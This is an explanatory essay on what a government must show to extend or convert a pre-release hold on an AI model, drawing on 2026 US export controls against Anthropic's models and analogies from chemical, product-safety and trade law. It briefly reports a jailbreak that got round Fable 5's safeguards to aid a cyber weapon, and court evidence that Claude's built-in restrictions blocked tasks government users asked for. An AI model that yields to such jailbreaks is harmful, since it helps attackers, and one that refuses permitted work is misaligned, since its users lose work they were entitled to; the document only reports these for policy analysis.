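# Legal standards for extending a pre-release AI hold or turning it into a prohibition

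## Release holds and the parts of a legal standard

A release hold is a fixed period in which a developer may not release a finished AI model while a government reviews it. Reviewers look for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. They do this before release because some releases can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and no later order will bring the copies back. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still switch the model off, but by then someone may already have gotten the harmful help they wanted.

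Governments already test models before release, mostly by agreement. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute does so on a voluntary basis. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have submitted models to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a note by the law firm Taft. As of December 2026, the US federal review period is formally voluntary. An executive order signed in June invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills and a discussion draft before Congress that would let the government block dangerous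 models. Congress has not enacted any of them.

Drafters therefore still have to decide what a government should have to show before it extends a hold or prohibits release. Their wording matters because one statute can allow a model's release while another that looks similar blocks it.

### When the hold runs out

If the government does nothing by the last day of the hold, the developer may release the model. If the government wants more time, it can order an extension, which is a further hold with its own end date. Or it can issue a prohibition, which is an order against release that has no end date or that the government keeps renewing until release no longer matters.

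That last clause is there because AI models lose their value quickly. If a developer has to hold a model back for a year, competitors may overtake it and nobody may want it any more, even if each order lasted only 90 days. A definition based only on whether an order had an end date would let officials effectively prohibit a model by repeatedly extending a hold. There is no agreed number of days after which a hold becomes a prohibition, because that depends on how quickly the model loses its value.

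A hold differs from a licensing scheme because the company may release its product if the hold expires without a decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a company must demonstrate safety before regulators permit it to market a product. Under that system, the product stays off the market if the agency never decides. US merger control is an example of a hold. Companies planning a large merger notify the antitrust agencies and generally wait 30 days. The agencies can lengthen the wait by asking for more documents, but they generally have to persuade a court to stop the deal from closing.

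### Model M

In a hypothetical case, a government has placed a new system, Model M, under a 30-day hold. On day 28, the testers report that Model M gave useful help with a biological-weapons task in some of their trials. The developer says its safeguards block this kind of help, but the testers have not had time to check.

This is an unresolved test finding, meaning a worrying or incomplete test result that neither side has explained or ruled out by the time the hold ends. "Some trials" could mean most of them or a handful. The help might go well beyond what a patient person could find in a library, or only slightly beyond it. Safeguards that stop a casual request may fail against someone who spends a week trying to get round them. More testing might settle these questions, but it would take more than two days.

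Whether officials may extend the hold on these facts depends on four parts of the legal standard: what they must conclude about the risk, how sure they must be, who has to supply the evidence and do the convincing, and how closely a court will review the decision.

The US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision contains all four parts of a legal standard. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit on workplace exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia, from ten parts per million to one. Justice Stevens's lead opinion faulted the agency for not first showing, on substantial evidence, that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk of material harm to health. "Significant risk" is the conclusion about danger, and "more likely than not" is the degree of certainty required. The agency bore the burden of proof, and "substantial evidence" was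 the standard for how closely courts would check its work.

### The threshold finding

The threshold finding is the conclusion about risk that the law requires before the government may act. It usually covers how likely, severe, and imminent the harm is.

A standard that requires likely harm does not necessarily require a probability above 50 percent. Justice Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water was plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing gasoline vapor significant. His opinion left the agency to use its judgment between those two figures. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a dispute over lead in gasoline, the federal appeals court in Washington treated danger as a product of probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can be enough.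 Under that reasoning, even quite small probabilities can count when a model might help kill thousands of people.

The timing requirement in a legal standard deserves more attention than it gets. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July 2026 version of the pending FRONTIER Act, which covers a "present or impending" risk. Free-speech law can be stricter. Mark and Scher expect that an order classifying AI research would survive only if the government could show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety, though they think an approval scheme for models would face an easier test. Suppose someone used Model M to start on a weapon the day after release, but might still need many months of laboratory work to finish it. A statute that requires imminent harm probably wouldn't cover Model M, but one that requires only imminent risk may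 cover it, because the risk arguably begins on release day.

### The ladder of proof

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be that the threshold finding is true. It is separate from the likelihood of the harm, though people often confuse the two. An engineer can be almost certain that a dam has a one-in-fifty chance of failing next year, even though the failure itself is unlikely. So a statute can combine a low threshold finding ("a one percent chance of mass casualties") with a demanding standard of proof, or a high threshold finding with a lax one.

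American lawyers usually arrange the standards as a ladder.

| Standard of proof | What the decision-maker needs | Typical US use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts pointing to the conclusion, more than a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | A fair probability | An arrest or a search warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Most civil lawsuits |
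| Clear and convincing evidence | Highly probable | Committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will |

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the highest of these standards and applies in criminal trials. Only preponderance has an obvious numerical threshold, anything over 50 percent. In 1978 Judge Jack Weinstein, of the federal trial court in Brooklyn, polled fellow judges on the rest, and those who gave a figure for clear and convincing evidence put it between 60 and 75 percent. The lower standards are vaguer and let officials take a limited step before any hearing, often on one side's information alone.

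The standard of proof determines how the risk of error is divided between the two sides. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a psychiatric commitment case, the Supreme Court reasoned that a preponderance standard splits that risk roughly equally, and that a person facing indefinite confinement should not have to bear half of it. US administrative law does not by default extend this reasoning to a company facing a permanent ban. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the securities regulator had permanently barred a man from working with investment advisers, and he argued that so heavy a penalty required clear and convincing proof. The Court held that a preponderance was enough in a formal agency hearing. If Congress wanted a higher standard for an AI prohibition decided in such a hearing, it would have to write that standard into law.

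### Two burdens

"Burden of proof" covers two duties that can fall on different parties. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence on a point. A party that fails to meet it loses the point without any weighing of the evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

In Model M's case, the testers hold the records of their trials, and the developer holds the results of any internal tests it ran on its safeguards. A statute could require the government to present the worrying result and then require the developer to present evidence that the safeguards work, while the government would still have to convince the decision-maker overall. The decision-maker would then disregard an assurance from the developer on day 28 unless data supported it, in which case they would weigh it against the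 government's evidence and could rule for the developer.

The evidence on each side of a case is sometimes equally strong, and the Supreme Court has dealt with the consequences. For years the US Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule to coal miners' claims for black lung benefits, under which a miner won if the evidence for and against the claim was equal. In *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) the Court struck the rule down, because federal administrative procedure law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for the order. After that, miners with evenly balanced evidence lost, even though the medical questions had not changed.

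### The standard of review

The developer can usually challenge the government's decision in court, and the standard of review is how closely the court checks that decision. Under the strictest standard, *de novo* review, the judge decides the matter afresh. More often in agency cases, the judge asks only whether substantial evidence supports the finding, meaning enough that a reasonable mind could accept it, or whether the agency acted arbitrarily, for instance by ignoring important data or giving no sensible explanation. A judge applying either of these last two tests may think the agency probably got it wrong and still uphold the order.

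Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court would settle what "significant risk" covers and defer to the agency, to some degree, only on whether Model M presents one. It would tend to defer more on scientific predictions. In a 1983 case about storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. Forecasting what strangers will do with a new AI model seems to fit that description, provided the agency has expertise in it.

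### One finding, different results

Suppose several countries use the same threshold finding, that releasing the model would create a significant risk of mass casualties. They differ only in who must persuade the decision-maker and how sure the decision-maker must be. The table gives the outcome for Model M at three levels of belief that the finding is true, taking "clear and convincing" as 70 percent. Real decision-makers do not calculate like this, but the arithmetic shows how the parts of the standard interact.

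| Who must persuade, and to what standard | 40% belief | 50% belief | 60% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government proves the risk, preponderance | Release | Release | Restriction |
| Government proves the risk, clear and convincing | Release | Release | Release |
| Developer disproves the risk, preponderance | Release | Restriction | Restriction |
| Developer disproves the risk, clear and convincing | Restriction | Restriction | Restriction |

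Under a preponderance standard, moving the burden from the government to the developer changes the outcome only at an exact tie, a smaller effect than one would expect from the politics of the subject. Under a clear and convincing evidence standard, the same move changes the outcome in every column, because the government then wins whenever belief in the risk is 30 percent or more, instead of only when it is over 70 percent. Comparing two proposals therefore requires considering the burden and the standard of proof together.

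The standard of judicial review can also change the outcome. Suppose officials apply a preponderance standard, put the probability at 60 percent, and extend the hold. The developer sues, and the judge would put it at 40 percent from the same test records. A judge who decides the question afresh will lift the hold, but one who asks only whether substantial evidence supports the officials' finding will most likely leave it in place, because reasonable people could read an unfinished biological-weapons test either way.

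Two practical features tilt the process further. A lawsuit can easily outlast a 30-day extension, so the outcome often depends on whether the court suspends the order while the case is pending, which judges decide quickly and on partial information. Courts also mainly review decisions to restrict a release, not decisions to allow one. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts presumptively may not second-guess an agency's decision not to use its enforcement powers. The developer can sue if officials extend the hold on Model M, but if they let it lapse on day 30 and the safeguards turn out not to work, it is doubtful that anyone could have sued to stop them.

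## Leaving the decision to the executive

On one view, the law shouldn't fix in advance what the government has to show. Officials would judge models case by case, on whatever they know about each one, and a statute would give them at most a broad phrase such as "national security". There would be no published threshold finding and no stated standard of proof. This is close to how the US government dealt with powerful new models in 2026, partly because Congress had given it nothing more specific.

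### Why discretion appeals

An executive with discretion can act quickly. If a model is helping people break into hospitals' computers, a rule that arrives six months later is little use. US export-control officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a license to export something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period needed for a new regulation. The AI developer Anthropic received such a letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in June and took two models offline within hours.

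Speed is a reason to let officials act before a hearing, but not much of a reason to leave them without a standard, because officials can apply a standard quickly. A police officer, for example, can decide in seconds whether there is probable cause for an arrest.

Secrecy is a better argument for leaving the decision to the executive. The best evidence of how a foreign intelligence service would use a model may be secret, and so may the list of power companies with unpatched security flaws. A published test would also show attackers which abilities worry the government, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. But a judge can read classified evidence in private, and a statute can state the finding officials must make without disclosing how they test for it.

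AI also changes faster than rules do. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities, and by the second week of June it had put a related model on general sale. An agency that started writing a threshold in April would probably still have been collecting comments in June. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global (2026). The pace of change is a strong argument against thresholds that name particular abilities or test scores, but a weaker one against a broadly worded finding such as "significant risk", which can still apply after the technology changes.

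### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before their planned release to "other trusted partners".

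Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or set a date by which early access must give way to a public launch. A developer and the government could in principle agree to limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely, so the order doesn't quite establish a 30-day review before public release.

The order also does not specify what officials would have to find to hold a model back after day 30. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says it is unclear what would happen if the period ended with testing unfinished or the two sides still disagreeing. Formally, the developer could release the model, because the arrangement is voluntary. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days, out of concern that it would stifle innovation.

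The drafters also added a disclaimer that the order's section on frontier models may not be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials can't cite that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but they can still use any power they already hold under another law, and they did so ten days later.

### The June 12 letter

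Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Mythos 5 is very good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic meant it for governments and selected organizations. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards over the same underlying abilities. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter about both. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

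The license requirement resembled a prohibition rather than a release hold, since the models were already on the market. It had no end date and would last until the bureau revised or rescinded it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the bureau to require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

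The threshold finding is therefore "unacceptable risk", a loose standard that sets no minimum probability or size of harm and lets the bureau itself decide what is acceptable. The regulation is more specific about who the dangerous users are, and the letter fits that part poorly because it covered every foreign national worldwide, while the rule concerns the military intelligence services of listed countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

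It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, argues that a user who types a prompt receives only an answer, not the model's weights or code, so the developer has not released the technology to anyone. The bureau's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under it. The government can reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a US model's answers. Rozenshtein also thinks that some dangerous answers might themselves qualify as controlled technology, and he found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

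Few of these questions would reach a judge through an ordinary lawsuit against an agency, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual judicial-review provisions of administrative law. A challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their statutory authority or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and argued, among other things, that the letter exceeded the government's authority. The company would have had a much harder time suing on the ground that officials had simply overestimated the risk.

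The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on June 16. According to the Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the letter referred to possible exploitation by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick seems to have recited the risk that the regulation requires and left out the facts that persuaded him of it.

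Those facts came out second-hand, and the two sides dispute them. Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, that could make a cyber weapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An outsider can't tell from these accounts who was right about the jailbreak.

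On June 26 Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, which ended the controls after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

It is unclear why the restrictions ended. S&P Global describes about two and a half weeks of negotiations. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the customer's lawsuit was pending. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in the US industry. A technical fix may also have mattered. Soon after the letter arrived, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggested that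 Commerce publish the nature of the threat and the steps needed to remove it. With such a list, one could at least check whether Anthropic had taken those steps by June 30.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had an easier time, and its case left even less of a written record. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. It said officials had asked for the limited release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements and argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, given what had happened to Anthropic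 two weeks before.

Kessler's testimony gives that reading some support. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the pathway in the executive order. Officials therefore kept a finished model off the general market for 12 days without making any public finding. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, it had no order to challenge in court.

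The administration reportedly finished the order's voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to see it.

### A test that developers cannot read

The main objection is that a developer can't meet a test without knowing what it requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview that nobody, including the administration, knew what the requirements were. A developer has to decide months before release how much to spend on safeguards and which misuses to test for, and without a threshold it has to guess. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), citing Politico, quotes Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in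 the Biden administration, as calling the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". Industry representatives also told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers, in case they ended up under export controls themselves.

A second and possibly more serious complaint is favoritism. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in court against Anthropic, publicly celebrated the June 12 letter. Allies of the administration deny that the feud influenced the decision. But without a published standard, it is hard to tell a sound decision about a dangerous model from retaliation. The Center for American Progress adds that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a rival company in which he had invested.

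Supporters of the June action have several replies. Sacks says Anthropic knew exactly what officials wanted, because they had asked it to fix a particular jailbreak and turned to export controls only when it refused. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) quotes a senior official praising Lutnick for "fixing a problem". Executive Order 14409 also allows officials to share their classified assessments with developers and directs officials to design the framework with them, so a company that takes part may well know the test even though the public doesn't.

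That last point probably resolves the objection for the largest developers, at least since August. It is little help to a small company that isn't part of the discussions, or to a legislator trying to check whether officials treat everyone alike.

The two sides disagree less about whether the government should have this power than about how officials should use it. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Even with a new statute, officials could keep using export controls. The pending FRONTIER Act addresses this with a clause that would make it the sole authority for such restrictions.

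### How far courts defer

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how judges treat a national-security finding about an AI company. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

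In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic and upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A reasonable fear that something might happen is much weaker than a finding that it probably will. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority did cite evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users had asked for. But the majority treated balancing the risks as a job for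 the President and the head of the department.

The court had refused in April to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. The designation therefore stayed in force for more than six months before the ruling. If a court likewise refused to suspend an order against releasing a model, a six-month delay could take up most of the model's commercial life.

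Anthropic won in California on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts that officials are owed deference on national security, then reviews their evidence. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. The government had based its risk assessment largely on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to Claude after deployment. In court, it backed away from that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticized them in the press.

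Judge Lin also compared the stated fear with what officials were doing at the time. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately afterwards, the department was still negotiating a contract with the company and describing the two sides as very close. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and that the designation was arbitrary.

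These rulings conflict less than they seem to. *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (MLex, 2026) reports that the government told the appeals court the designations were distinct actions under different statutes. The measures in the California case also went much further, because officials had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and had barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts should separate genuine security judgments from pretexts, and the California record contained unusually good evidence for doing so. The government might have fared better in that case if officials had said less and written a longer memorandum.

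Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, thought the California decision gave too little weight to what the military needs from a supplier. But even he agrees, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review. The Washington ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

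Both cases were about what the government and its contractors buy. An order against release stops a company from selling to anybody, so judges might review it more closely, even apart from the constitutional limits on such orders. If officials used export controls again, though, the exemption from ordinary review would tend to reduce that scrutiny.

### Model M under executive judgment

Suppose the officials handling Model M had the powers US officials had in 2026. The executive order would not help them much. Its classified benchmark measures hacking ability, so a worrying biological-weapons result might not make Model M a covered model. And because the framework is voluntary, the developer could still release the model on day 30.

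Officials could ask the developer to wait, as they asked OpenAI, and after the June 12 letter many developers would probably agree. If this developer refused, they could send it an is-informed letter. Just Security's note on the Anthropic directive explains that Commerce can privately require a license for activities that it finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. That rule fits Model M better than the military-intelligence rule fitted Fable 5. "May involve" is an easy standard to meet, and the testers' report on day 28 could well meet it. But an export control covers only foreign nationals. A developer that could check its users' citizenship might go on selling to Americans, including any who wanted to make a weapon.

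Based on the same report, officials could extend the hold by two weeks, block the release with no end date, or allow it. They would not have to settle any of the open questions about the trials or the safeguards first, and none of these choices would break a published rule. The developer would have two days left and no way of knowing whether to use them to test its safeguards, dispute the trials or call the White House.

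## Reasonable grounds or an unresolved test finding

A statute could let officials extend the hold on Model M after a modest showing, without giving them the unrestricted discretion they had in June 2026. The reasoning is that an extension gives the government time to investigate, so it makes little sense to require it to first prove what it wants to find out.

A short extension is most useful when the extra testing is likely to catch a failure. Suppose officials put the chance that Model M's safeguards fail at 10 percent, and two more weeks of testing would catch a failure four times out of five, with no false alarms. If the testers then find nothing, the chance of a hidden failure drops to about 2 percent. If the test would catch a failure only one time in twenty, a clean result leaves the chance at about 9.5 percent, and the developer has lost two weeks of sales for very little new information.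 If officials had to show that the safeguards probably fail, they could not extend the hold in either case.

The modest showing can be made in two ways. Reasonable grounds are specific facts that point to danger. An unresolved test finding requires only an open material question, meaning one whose answer could change the decision. If the testers watched Model M correct a mistake in a recipe for a toxin, they have reasonable grounds. If they got access to the model late and never ran the biology tests, they have an open question but no particular reason to suspect danger.

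### Suspecting and believing

Courts have long considered how much evidence "reasonable grounds" requires, mostly in cases about arrests and searches. In *Hussien v Chong Fook Kam* (1970), an appeal from Malaysia, Lord Devlin described suspicion as "a state of conjecture or surmise where proof is lacking". The High Court of Australia set a higher standard for belief in *George v Rockett* (1990). Believing something means leaning towards accepting it, and facts that justify a suspicion may not justify a belief.

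UK product-safety law uses these two levels for different restrictions. Under regulation 11 of *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005*, an enforcement authority may suspend a product from sale if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting a breach, but only for as long as it needs to organize safety evaluations and checks. Under regulation 14, the authority needs reasonable grounds for believing that the product is dangerous before it may serve a withdrawal notice, which has no end date. Business Companion's *General product safety*, a guide for traders, describes suspension as a temporary ban during testing and withdrawal as a permanent one.

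A short restriction requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, while a longer one requires reasonable grounds to believe that the product is dangerous. A missing test certificate might meet the first standard but would rarely meet the second. Even the higher standard doesn't require proof, since an authority can have good grounds for believing something that turns out to be false.

Regulation 14 also limits when the authority may withdraw a product already on the market. It may generally do so only when the company's own response is inadequate, unless the risk is serious and urgent. This limit does not cover products that have not been sold yet, so it would not help the developer of an unreleased model. The *Explanatory Note* to the regulations adds a general duty to act proportionately and to take account of the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a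 serious risk before the science is settled.

The older *Consumer Protection Act 1987, Section 14* covers breaches of specific safety rules and limits suspension more tightly. An authority can suspend goods on suspicion for six months at most, and its notice must state the grounds for that suspicion. It can't serve another notice on the same person for the same goods unless, by the time the first expires, it has started a prosecution or asked a court to order the goods forfeited. A court will order forfeiture only if it is satisfied that someone broke a safety rule.

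Section 14 also requires the authority to compensate the trader for the loss if the goods broke no safety rule and the trader did nothing to bring the notice on. This partly makes up for how hard it is to get a notice lifted early. A magistrates' court in England may set one aside only if it is satisfied that there was no breach, and the trader has to prove this.

Compensation for wrongful holds would be harder to adopt for AI. A council that wrongly suspends sales of a batch of toasters owes a manageable sum, but six months of lost sales on a leading model could amount to billions of dollars. The risk of owing that much might lead officials to release a model they had good reason to hold. Capping compensation or making the hold much shorter would reduce the problem.

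### Chemicals with too little data

US chemicals law contains both forms of the modest showing. Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), printed in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, requires a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. EPA must then make one of several determinations.

| EPA's determination | What follows |
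|---|---|
| The chemical "presents" an unreasonable risk | EPA must restrict it as far as necessary to protect against the risk, and may ban it |
| Information is lacking, and the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk | EPA must issue an order that bans or limits it, and the company may start only within the order's terms |
| EPA has too little information for a reasoned evaluation | The same kind of order |
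| The company will make large quantities, and substantial exposure or release into the environment is likely or possible | The same kind of order |
| The chemical is "not likely to present" an unreasonable risk | The company may start at once |

The phrase "may present" sets a standard close to reasonable grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington interpreted it in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), a case about a different section of the Act, under which EPA can order companies to test chemicals. The court held that EPA needed a more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting an unreasonable risk but did not have to show that the risk probably existed.

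The third row is almost purely an unresolved finding. EPA needs only a gap in the data large enough to prevent a reasoned evaluation, not a sign of danger. A company with a harmless but poorly studied chemical can therefore face the same kind of order under TSCA as a company whose chemical looks toxic. The FDA can likewise stop a drug trial when it has too little information to judge the risk.

The order can be a limit instead of a ban, which makes this less harsh than it sounds. EPA can cap the quantity, require protective equipment or forbid discharges into rivers while the company gathers data. A UK authority can similarly consent to sales of a suspended product, subject to conditions. Officials dealing with Model M could likewise allow its release to hospitals and vetted laboratories, or with its biology features switched off, until the testers finish. Such limits would not work if the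 developer wanted to publish the weights, because nobody could recall them afterwards.

Section 5 sets no end date for these orders, so a company that can't afford the tests may stay under one indefinitely. If the order is a complete ban, the government has in effect prohibited the chemical because data are missing. A legislator who wanted to copy TSCA for AI would need to decide whether that was acceptable. Such a ban is easier to defend for a chemical, which a company could still sell five years later, than for an AI model, which may be obsolete by then.

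EPA may also extend the 90-day review "for good cause", by no more than 90 days in total, and must publish the extension and its reasons. A company can challenge the extension in court. The Act doesn't define good cause. J. J. Keller's *Extension of the review period* (2022) reproduces EPA's rule for notices about new microorganisms, which lets the agency "unilaterally determine" that good cause exists, as long as it tells the company how long the extension will last and why.

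This combination of a low standard and a firm cap would be a good model for extending an AI hold if the cap had more effect in practice. If EPA misses the deadline, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but it still has to make a determination, and the company can't start until it does. Congress turned the hold into approval regulation when it amended the Act in 2016. Before then, a company could go ahead when the review period ran out.

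The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that EPA had met the 90-day deadline less than 10 percent of the time over the previous six years. Companies also often agree to pause the deadline because they may otherwise face a restrictive order. OpenAI's consent to a limited release of GPT-5.6 shows how AI developers could make similar concessions. A cap on extensions protects a developer only if the developer may release the model when the time runs out, and it protects much less if officials can press the developer to waive the cap.

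### Provisional measures and hypothetical risks

International trade law also has a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) covers national rules on food safety and on animal and plant diseases. A country normally has to base such rules on a scientific risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows the country to act provisionally on the pertinent information it has, but it must seek the information it lacks and review the measure within a reasonable time.

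Japan lost a dispute in 1999 because it had not met those last two duties. It required exporting countries to show, separately for each variety of a fruit, that their treatment killed codling moths. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the data Japan had gathered did not address the main question of whether the treatment worked differently on different varieties. Japan had also not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time, although the missing information would have been fairly easy to get.

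A second Japanese case, decided in 2003, is important for AI testing because it distinguished doubt that remains after a proper risk assessment from an inability to make one. Japan restricted imports of American apples to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease, and argued that scientific uncertainty allowed it to use Article 5.7. The Appellate Body disagreed. It held that evidence is insufficient when it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk, and scientists had studied fire blight thoroughly, even though some doubt remained. In a 2008 dispute over beef from cattle treated with hormones, the Appellate Body added that the mere possibility of further research doesn't make existing evidence insufficient.

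By that reasoning, the evidence on Model M is insufficient on day 28, because the risk depends heavily on safeguards that nobody outside the company has tested. If the testers then spend three weeks attacking the safeguards and fail to break them, the evidence is sufficient, even though a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

The EU's courts took a compatible position in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99). Farmers had long fed pigs and poultry small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the EU's Council of Ministers banned this use, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, sued over the ban.

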